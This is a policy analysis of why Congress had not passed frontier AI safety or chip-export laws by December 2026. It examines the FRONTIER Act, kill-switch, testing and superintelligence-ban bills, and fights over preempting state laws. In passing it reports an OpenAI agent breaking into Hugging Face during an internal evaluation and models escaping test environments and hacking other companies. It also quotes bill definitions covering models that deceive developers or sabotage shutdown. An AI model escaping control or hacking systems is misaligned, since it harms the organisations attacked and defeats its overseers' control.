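# Why Congress Has Not Passed AI Risk-Management or Chip-Access Laws

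## The two kinds of bill and the steps to becoming law

Only Congress can pass federal statutes, and it has passed very few about artificial intelligence. By 6 December 2026 it had enacted no law requiring developers of the most capable AI models to manage the risk of a catastrophe, and no law setting who may buy or use the advanced chips those models run on. Members of both parties had proposed both kinds of law. In the meantime, presidents have acted through executive orders, export licenses and voluntary agreements with companies, and some states have passed laws. For example, California's governor signed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

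A risk-management bill would require developers of frontier models to assess, disclose, test for or limit severe risks from those models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and bills often define them by the computing power used to train them. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would make large developers publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and submit to independent audits.

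A chip-access bill would set rules for who may buy, receive or remotely use advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, for example, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

No federal agency has general authority over what a frontier developer builds, so a risk-management bill has to create that authority. The executive branch already controls chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), so a chip-access bill mostly takes discretion away from the president. A president may therefore have more reason to resist a chip-access bill than a risk-management bill.

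### From introduction to signature

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. House bills carry an H.R. number and Senate bills an S. number, and sponsors often introduce matching texts in both chambers. Some publish a discussion draft to collect objections before they commit to a text.

Each chamber then refers the bill to the committee or committees with jurisdiction over its subject. Export controls belong to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. AI safety isn't clearly assigned to any one committee, since a single bill can involve commerce, science and homeland security. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing on the bill and then a markup, the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. The chair can decline to hold either, and most bills never get past this stage.

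The House can pass a bill by a simple majority once the Rules Committee, which the majority party's leaders control, has set the terms of debate. Leaders can skip that step for uncontroversial bills, but those bills then need a two-thirds vote. Passing a bill is harder in the Senate because, unless every senator consents to a vote, supporters need cloture, a vote to end debate that normally takes 60 of the 100 senators. Cloture also takes time, since senators must wait before voting on the motion and opponents can claim up to 30 more hours of debate afterward. A leader with a crowded schedule may therefore not call up a bill even if it has the votes to pass.

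Both chambers must pass identical text. One can accept the other's version, they can trade amendments, or negotiators can write a compromise that both chambers then vote on. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law unless Congress has adjourned and so prevented its return, in which case it does not become law.

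A bill can become law within months of its introduction. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up federal permits for energy and other infrastructure projects, was introduced in September 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it, well above the 60 votes that cloture requires, and passed it later that month. The House passed it on 1 December by 249 to 176, The Ritz Herald reported, and President Trump signed it on 3 December, according to The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). However, the bill followed years of negotiation, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*.

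A sponsor who cannot get floor time can try to attach the text to a must-pass bill, which is one that Congress expects to enact on schedule. The main one for AI is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the fiscal year 2027 version had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee by mid-October. An attached proposal does not need its own cloture vote, but it must go through an additional round of private negotiations over the final text, in which a few committee leaders can remove it.

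A bill has to complete all these steps within a single two-year Congress. The 119th Congress began on 3 January 2025 and ends at noon on 3 January 2027. The president can still sign a bill in the days that follow if both chambers have already passed it. A member of the 120th Congress has to reintroduce any other bill under a new number. Earlier votes don't carry over, so the bill goes back to committee even if one chamber had passed it.

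### Where the main bills stood on 6 December 2026

The statuses below come mostly from Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list last updated on 3 August. Its labels distinguish introduced bills from those that have passed a chamber or become law, so they do not show whether a committee has voted. Later updates come from *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which follows the FRONTIER Act to 1 December, and *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland), which follows the chip bills to 3 December. The one draft in the table comes from Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

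| Bill | What it would do | Furthest step found | Status as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk-management bills** | | | |
| Great American AI Act | Set frontier safety duties and block some state AI laws for three years | Discussion draft | June 2026, Future of Privacy Forum |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Require risk plans, audits and incident reports; allow emergency orders against a model | Introduced; one sponsor is rewriting it | 1 December 2026, Lau and colleagues |
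| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down | Introduced | 3 August 2026, Steptoe |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Require reports of dangerous events within seven days | Introduced | 3 August 2026, Steptoe |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bar the release of superintelligence; pause advanced development until a safety agency exists | Introduced in both chambers | 18 November 2026, Crowell & Moring |
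| **Chip-access bills** | | | |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) | Ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and remote access to them | Leaders agreed to add it to the final NDAA; not yet law | 3 December 2026, Eastland |
| Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) | Require location tracking for advanced chips | Leaders agreed to add it to the final NDAA; not yet law | 3 December 2026, Eastland |
| MATCH Act (H.R. 8170 / S. 4281) | Restrict exports of chipmaking machines to China | Leaders agreed to add it to the final NDAA; not yet law | 3 December 2026, Eastland |
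| GAIN AI Act (H.R. 5885 / S. 3150) | Give US buyers priority over buyers in countries such as China | Introduced; negotiators left it out of the 2025 NDAA | 3 August 2026, Steptoe |
| RESTRICT Act (H.R. 6879) | Prohibit most sales of top chips to countries of concern | Introduced | 3 August 2026, Steptoe |

Three chip-access bills in the table could become law through a single defense bill, while none of the risk-management bills appears to have reached a floor vote. This account of the chip bills relies on people who described private negotiations to Eastland anonymously. On 3 December the negotiators had not yet released the text of the defense bill, which still needed final passage and a signature.

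### How much of the failure is ordinary

Most bills fail, so an AI bill's failure is not surprising by itself. Rogers (2025), writing for the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, reported that 3.3% of bills passed in the 118th Congress. In 2025, the first year of the 119th, lawmakers introduced 11,815 bills, and Rogers counted 274 of them, or about 2.3%, as "successful." That count may include measures that did not need the president's signature, in which case the share that became law was even lower.

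Figures for AI bills depend heavily on what one counts. Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* counted 145 AI bills in the 119th Congress by about February 2026, of which one (0.7%) had succeeded. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counted 107 AI bills before the 118th Congress in 2024 alone.

Stanford HAI counts only enacted laws, and it counts a large package as one law however many AI provisions it contains. By that rule, the United States passed 25 AI-related laws from 2016 through 2025. Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a similar number using a different method. Of the hundreds of bills containing the term "artificial intelligence" that members had introduced since the 115th Congress opened in 2017, fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, or roughly seven per Congress at most.

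*Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Rathinam, 2025) analyzes 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, a much larger figure than Stanford's. Most came from defense authorization acts. The most likely reason for the difference is that the paper's database lists the AI provisions of a defense act separately, where Stanford would record one law.

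These rules differ too much to give a clean success rate for each Congress, but a rough comparison is possible for the 119th. If AI bills succeeded at Rogers's 2.3%, 145 of them would produce about three successes. Legis1 found one. If each bill's outcome were independent, which is a generous assumption, one or fewer successes would occur by chance about one time in seven. At the previous Congress's 3.3%, the chance would be about one in twenty. Legis1's count also stopped with almost a year of the Congress left. AI bills may therefore do somewhat worse than other bills, but these numbers alone are not enough to establish that.

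MultiState found that state legislators introduced 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted 145 of them, or 12%, compared with an average of under 15% for all state bills. AI bills therefore seem to pass at roughly the normal rate in the states, as they do in Congress. The normal rate is several times higher in the states, which explains much of the difference between state and congressional activity on AI.

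The base rate cannot explain why a particular bill failed. Members introduce many bills to make a point, with no expectation of a vote, and these lower the average. A bill with sponsors in both parties and support from leadership should have a much better chance than 2 or 3 percent. The GAIN AI Act had reached the last stage of the defense bill in 2025 when negotiators dropped it, so the low base rate is a poor explanation for its failure.

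### The AI laws that did pass

The clearest AI law of the 119th Congress is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice. It was the only enacted law on Steptoe's list in August 2026. The permitting law of December 2026 is less clearly an AI law. According to CBS News, it requires data centers to pay for the new power generation and transmission they need, but it does not regulate the AI models they run.

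Beyond these, Congress has mostly passed AI provisions as part of larger bills. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, counts 37 AI-related sections in the NDAA that became law in December 2025. They include rules on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Earlier Congresses did much the same. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which the Congressional Research Service considers arguably the most expansive AI law, passed as part of a defense bill and set up a White House office and an advisory committee. The AI in Government Act of 2020 was part of a spending bill and pushed federal agencies to adopt AI. The Advancing American AI Act, in the defense bill for fiscal year 2023, required most agencies to list their uses of AI. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directed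 science agencies to support AI research and technical standards.

Most of these laws fund research or tell the government how to use AI. The two that put new duties on private companies deal with harms that voters can easily picture: fake nude images and higher electricity bills. None of the laws requires developers to show that a model is safe or gives an official the power to block a model. The two laws do show that Congress will sometimes regulate technology companies, so a blanket refusal to do so cannot explain why it has not passed AI risk-management or chip-access laws.

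The bills that passed only one chamber look similar. By August 2026 the Senate had passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. The House had passed a children's online safety package that includes chatbot disclosures, and two bills to help small businesses learn to use AI.

### Six explanations

Ordinary attrition may explain only part of why these bills have not passed. There are six proposed explanations for the rest. They overlap, and one that fits the chip-access bills may fit the risk-management bills poorly.

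- Design disputes. Sponsors may agree that frontier models need rules and still disagree over which companies to cover, who audits them and when an official can halt a model. By 1 December Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes.
- State laws. A federal safety bill raises the question of preemption, meaning whether it overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies want one national rule, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A sponsor can lose votes by including preemption and lose others by leaving it out.
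- Committee and calendar limits. Chairs guard their jurisdiction and floor time is short. If this were the main obstacle, bills with broad support would stall without anyone having voted against them, and attachment to a must-pass bill would rescue some.
- Industry pressure. Senator Jim Banks, the Republican sponsor of the GAIN AI Act, told the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on 3 December that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill. The difficulty is to separate what lobbying changed from what lawmakers would have done anyway.
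- Presidential opposition. Eastland reports that the White House backed Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act. A veto threat can stop a bill long before it reaches the president's desk, because leaders hesitate to spend floor time on something that needs two-thirds to survive.
- Executive action. An order or a license can make a statute seem less urgent. In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary arrangement for some frontier developers to share models with the government before release. On this account demand for a law should grow when the executive loosens its own rules, as it did in December 2025 when it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

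## Writing a frontier safety bill

Anyone drafting a frontier safety bill has to decide which developers it covers, what they must do, who checks on them, and whether an official may stop a model. The 74-page FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) specifies all four. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring.

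The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft covered workforce training and AI literacy as well as frontier models. For frontier developers, it proposed transparency rules, incident reports, independent verification and whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought that its override of state laws made it harmful on balance.

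The sponsors then limited the bill to frontier models and narrowed the override. They also left out the whistleblower protections, which Obernolte had already proposed in a separate bill. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, called the result the strongest AI safety proposal to date. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was less enthusiastic in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

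### Whom to cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. 100,000 chips that each sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 12 days to reach that total. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

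Computing power is a convenient test because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it is a rough guide to danger, because better algorithms let later developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. If a model trained with 5×10²⁵ operations turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

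Above the threshold, the duties grow with the size of the company. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an annual auditor; register; report risks from internal use |
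| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, defended the tiers as a way to regulate a handful of companies while leaving startups alone.

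A company has to pass both the revenue and spending tests to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $12 billion building a very powerful model and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor. If it never released the model, it would not have to produce a model report either. Dropping the revenue test would close this gap, and it would be hard to argue that a company spending $1 billion on AI is too small to regulate.

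### What developers would have to do

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk." That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of these:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that goes beyond what is publicly available
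- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of the developer or a user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also would not cover thousands of small frauds that together cost $2 billion, unless a court treated them as one incident.

Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework explaining how they set risk thresholds, test models against them, protect model weights (the numbers, set during training, that make a model work) and decide whether to release a model or use it internally. Because this requirement alone would reward companies for promising very little, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements.

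Every frontier developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. These incidents include theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Large developers would also send a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

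The duty to cover internal use looks well judged. Two days before the bill's introduction, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. Representative Erin Houchin, another Republican co-sponsor, cited a breakout from a developer's test environment that week as the kind of incident companies shouldn't be able to keep secret. The bill exempts deception that a test was designed to elicit, but its "loss of control" category has no exception for testing. OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control" and a company could dispute what the term covers.

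### Who would check

An auditor would check each year whether a large developer has followed its own framework, while a verifier would judge whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. Developers would pay for both, but could not make an auditor's fee depend on the result. A verifier would have to show the Under Secretary that it is independent of the AI industry before it could get a license.

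Verifiers would judge a model's safeguards adequate if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to be extremely useful could therefore pass despite a sizable risk. There is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk, so two competent verifiers could disagree about the same model. A drafter could instead set a fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe. That would be stricter, but the probability would be just as difficult to measure.

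At least every six months, the verifier must send its findings to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The company has 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommended fix, and the verifier has another seven to judge that response. The listed fines apply to failures to hire a verifier, give it access, respond or publish. A bad assessment does not itself lead to a fine, though the Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections mandatory.

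Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms might enter the market without some protection, since one mistake could bankrupt them. But this immunity is so broad that the main risk to a careless verifier would be losing its license.

Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor. For very large developers, the duty to hire a verifier would begin up to a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take a client. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days allowed, these developers might have no verifier until at least 18 months after enactment.

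### When the government could stop a model

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would take effect as soon as the bill became law and would apply to every frontier developer, including those with no revenue.

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
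2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, based on a written finding, for 90 days. Each renewal lasts up to 90 more days and needs a new finding.

A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Before then, it can challenge a provisional order there only on constitutional grounds, so the government could keep a product off the market for 45 days without any judge reviewing the evidence. In return, the developer gets short time limits and a hearing. Orders also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, which prevents an obvious way to evade them.

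The same section would be the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would know which procedure to expect, but a president who thought it too slow could not use another law unless that law expressly referred to this section.

### What ten days of violation could cost

Suppose a company called Northlight had $3 billion in revenue over the past 36 months and spent $12 billion on AI development. It trained a model with 0.8×10²⁶ operations, then used another 0.5×10²⁶ for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.3×10²⁶, so it is a frontier model even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

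Northlight spends enough to be a very large developer, but its revenue is below $5 billion, so it is only a large one. It must publish and follow a framework, hire an annual auditor, register with the Commerce Department, publish a report with each new model, and report incidents and internal risks. It does not need a licensed verifier. If its 36-month revenue rose above $5 billion, it would have at least 90 days to hire one.

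Now suppose that Northlight learns that someone has stolen its model weights, and it files its report ten days after the 72-hour deadline. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation:

10 days × $1 million = $10 million

Northlight spends about $11 million a day on AI development, so the largest possible fine would be slightly less than one day's spending. A court could also order it to comply. Other violations carry different fines. Ten days without registration would cost $100,000, at $10,000 a day. Ten days of defying an emergency order could cost $100 million, at $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years.

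The ordinary fines alone seem too small to worry the largest developers. The bill relies more on publicity, court orders and the emergency power, and it lets state attorneys general who opt in bring cases if the federal government does not. It creates no new right for victims to sue a developer, but Trahan's own CLAIM Act and a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring.

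### Three other designs

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has also joined Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, in proposing federal testing. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want developers to keep a working off switch. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence.

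| Bill | Covers | Main requirement | Can the government stop a model? | Penalty for ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Risk frameworks, audits, incident reports | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $10 million; up to $100 million for defying an order |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with no revenue test | Take part in Energy Department testing | Only if the developer does not take part | At least $10 million |
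| Lieu-Moran | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year | Keep the ability to shut systems down | Yes, after a covered incident | Up to $20 million; up to $200 million for defying an order |
| Sanders-Casar | Models of at least 10²⁵ operations | Stop advanced development until new rules exist; never build superintelligence | Yes, by default | No daily fine reported; up to 20 years in prison for individuals |

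The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Energy Department run classified tests on advanced models. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model unless they took part. However, the bill sets no passing score, so a developer could still release a model that did badly on every test.

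The argument for this design is that Congress does not yet know enough to write permanent rules. The department would have 360 days to recommend an oversight system based on its test results, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) also presents the design as a way to get "real transparency" before release.

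The best objection to the bill came from a blog that tracks security legislation. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill provides no new funding and argued that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is already regulation in practice, and would certainly grow. The funding objection seems stronger. The department would have 90 days to set up secure tests that match or exceed the attacks models face in the real world, which would take specialist staff and a lot of computing power. The sponsors hardly hide the prospect of more regulation, since the bill directs the department to consider licensing, and even nationalization if superintelligence seems likely.

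The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require developers to be able to cut off users, stop a system from running and shut it down. They would have to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After such an incident, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown.

Lieu argues that powerful systems can "go rogue" or resist human intervention, so the government needs clear authority to shut them down, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). His bill would allow an order after ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from conduct the developer did not intend, which is much less harm than the FRONTIER Act addresses. It would also allow an order if a model sabotaged a shutdown command, even if no one was hurt. However, the department would have to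 wait for an incident, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act before any harm occurred.

The most damaging objection is that the bill might not have covered the breach that came just before it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that covered incidents must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing," and the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agent got out. Even then, the bill might not cover the model, because nobody could buy it yet. The department could widen the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule, but only Congress could remove the testing exemption. An off switch also does little once a developer has published a model's weights,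 since anyone may have a copy.

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that the House version (H.R. 10538) would bar companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning covered systems, or releasing any not yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, and a company that broke it would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty."

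The case for the bill rests largely on AI companies' own statements. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors noted that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to halt or delay work if their models outran their safeguards. They argued that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise after their systems escaped control and hacked other companies. If the companies are right about the danger, it makes little sense to wait until a catastrophe is imminent before acting.

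Critics reply that slowing American developers would weaken US competitiveness. The bill makes international agreements and export controls a goal of US policy, but this only partly addresses the objection, because the domestic pause would take effect whether or not other countries agreed. The risk to competitiveness depends on how far behind foreign developers are and whether their governments would join an agreement, and the bill cannot guarantee either.

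A ban worded like the bill's summary could also cover products already on sale. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, counts a system as superintelligent if it can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks." On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. The Standard describes a narrower definition, under which a system must surpass human abilities across most fields or be able to take actions that could destroy or disempower humanity. The pause also has no fixed end, so an administration that disliked the new department could prolong the pause by leaving the department's posts empty.

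### Trahan's November revision

On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. The bill would widen incident reporting, according to Lau and colleagues, citing Politico. It would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does most of the work of developing its successors. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

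The July version covers internal use of models but has no rules specific to AI-assisted AI development. Members have proposed milder and stricter ways to fill that gap. A bill from Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, would mostly have the government track the capability. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for help building the tools to pace automated AI development. Representative Ro Khanna plans to go further and prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. Trahan's version falls between the two, letting the work continue but requiring companies to tell outsiders about it.

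Lau and colleagues don't say why Obernolte had not signed on. The most likely reason is how Trahan's revision treats state laws. In July he promised developers "clear rules of the road," and his office advertised a uniform national standard. Under the revision, a company would take on the federal duties and still have to follow every stricter state law, so it would lose much of what the original bargain offered. He may also object to the new duties, or he may just be waiting for the text.

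Trahan has less reason to wait for her Republican co-author than she had in July, because Democrats won both chambers in November. She may advance the bill without him. That could get a stronger bill through the House, but she would lose the co-author who made it bipartisan from the start.

### Could one bill combine them?

Three of the four designs fit together fairly well. The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill use the same 10²⁶ threshold, and federal tests would give the Secretary of Commerce better evidence for an emergency order. The off switch could be one of the minimum requirements for a developer's framework. It would also make emergency orders more useful by giving developers a quick way to suspend a model.

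The drafter would still have to settle some conflicts. Lieu and Moran would let Homeland Security stop a model, while the FRONTIER Act gives that power to Commerce alone where the risk is catastrophic and imminent. Companies would also need a single deadline for reporting incidents instead of separate ones of 72 hours and 15 days. Compulsory testing before release would probably meet White House resistance, because Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. These choices are hard but ordinary for a committee, and Lieu is already drafting a bill that would combine testing, audits and disclosure.

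Combining the texts would create a procedural problem, however, because the merged bill could need review by three House committees. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and the Kill Switch Act to the Homeland Security Committee. A sponsor might do better to write the off switch into the FRONTIER Act and leave enforcement with Commerce, which would give the Homeland Security Committee a weaker claim to review the bill.

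The Sanders-Casar bill conflicts with the FRONTIER Act because it forbids advanced development until the government has written rules for it, while the FRONTIER Act lets companies build a model unless the government finds an imminent danger. A compromise could include a conditional pause, for example one that began automatically when a model resisted shutdown, but supporters of a ban would be giving up their main demand. Design differences among the other three bills help explain why drafting is slow, but they are a weaker explanation for why nothing has passed. Disagreement over state laws may be harder to resolve through drafting, because a bill can't both give companies a single national standard and let stricter state laws stand.

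## Deciding which state AI laws to override

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. If Congress passes a safety law without mentioning the states, courts strike down only the state rules that conflict with it. Congress can also write a preemption clause, which blocks state laws on a subject whether or not they conflict. The fight over state AI laws is about which of them such a clause should block.

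A company that already follows state rules has little reason to want federal ones unless they replace the state rules, as they would under a preemption clause. Preemption also attracts Republicans who would otherwise oppose new regulation. Obernolte supported a 2025 attempt to block most state AI laws, and Bullock reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join a bill with preemption before he persuaded Trahan. She accepted preemption in return for audits and incident reports. But preemption loses the support of unions, consumer groups, many Democrats and some conservatives, because it takes away states' power to deal with harms that Congress has ignored.

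### The state laws at stake

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 are the state laws closest to the federal bills. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They require large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation, and the other two states can fine them up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois also requires independent audits. California's law took effect in January 2026, and Illinois legislators passed theirs in May.

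### The 2025 moratorium

The first attempt to block state AI laws offered no federal rules in their place. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on those laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget package. Congress can pass such a package through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy aim, and keeping that provision then takes 60 votes.

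A ban on state AI laws has no obvious effect on the federal budget, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had to connect it to money through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays states to extend internet service. His first text mentioned BEAD only in passing, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, from the Center for American Progress. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, raised concerns, Cruz rewrote the text to tie enforcement more closely to BEAD.

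Cruz's rewrite made the moratorium harder to defend. The bill added $500 million to BEAD, but the center, a liberal think tank, argued that the new wording probably put the program's full $42.5 billion at risk. The text barred state laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI and allowed those that "facilitate" it, a distinction that courts would have spent years interpreting. It also dropped the House's exemption for state criminal laws, so it might have blocked a Utah law that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

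Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz, then turned against it. She said it could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives," and that Congress should pass its own child-safety and privacy laws before blocking the states'. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The opposition was much smaller than that margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium and later promised to bring the idea back. Republicans held 53 seats, so four defectors were enough to defeat the moratorium if every Democrat opposed it. Once it was going to lose, its supporters had little reason to vote for it publicly. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, still concluded that it failed because of its drafting and the reconciliation rules, not because nearly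 every senator rejects preemption.

### The defense bill and the executive order

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing AI laws. On 17 November 2025 House leaders were reportedly considering attaching the measure to the annual defense bill, and Trump endorsed a national standard the next day. The defense bill is not a reconciliation bill, so the Byrd rule did not apply, but supporters needed 60 Senate votes, including at least seven Democrats, and had no federal safety standard to offer them in return. The attempt failed (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*).

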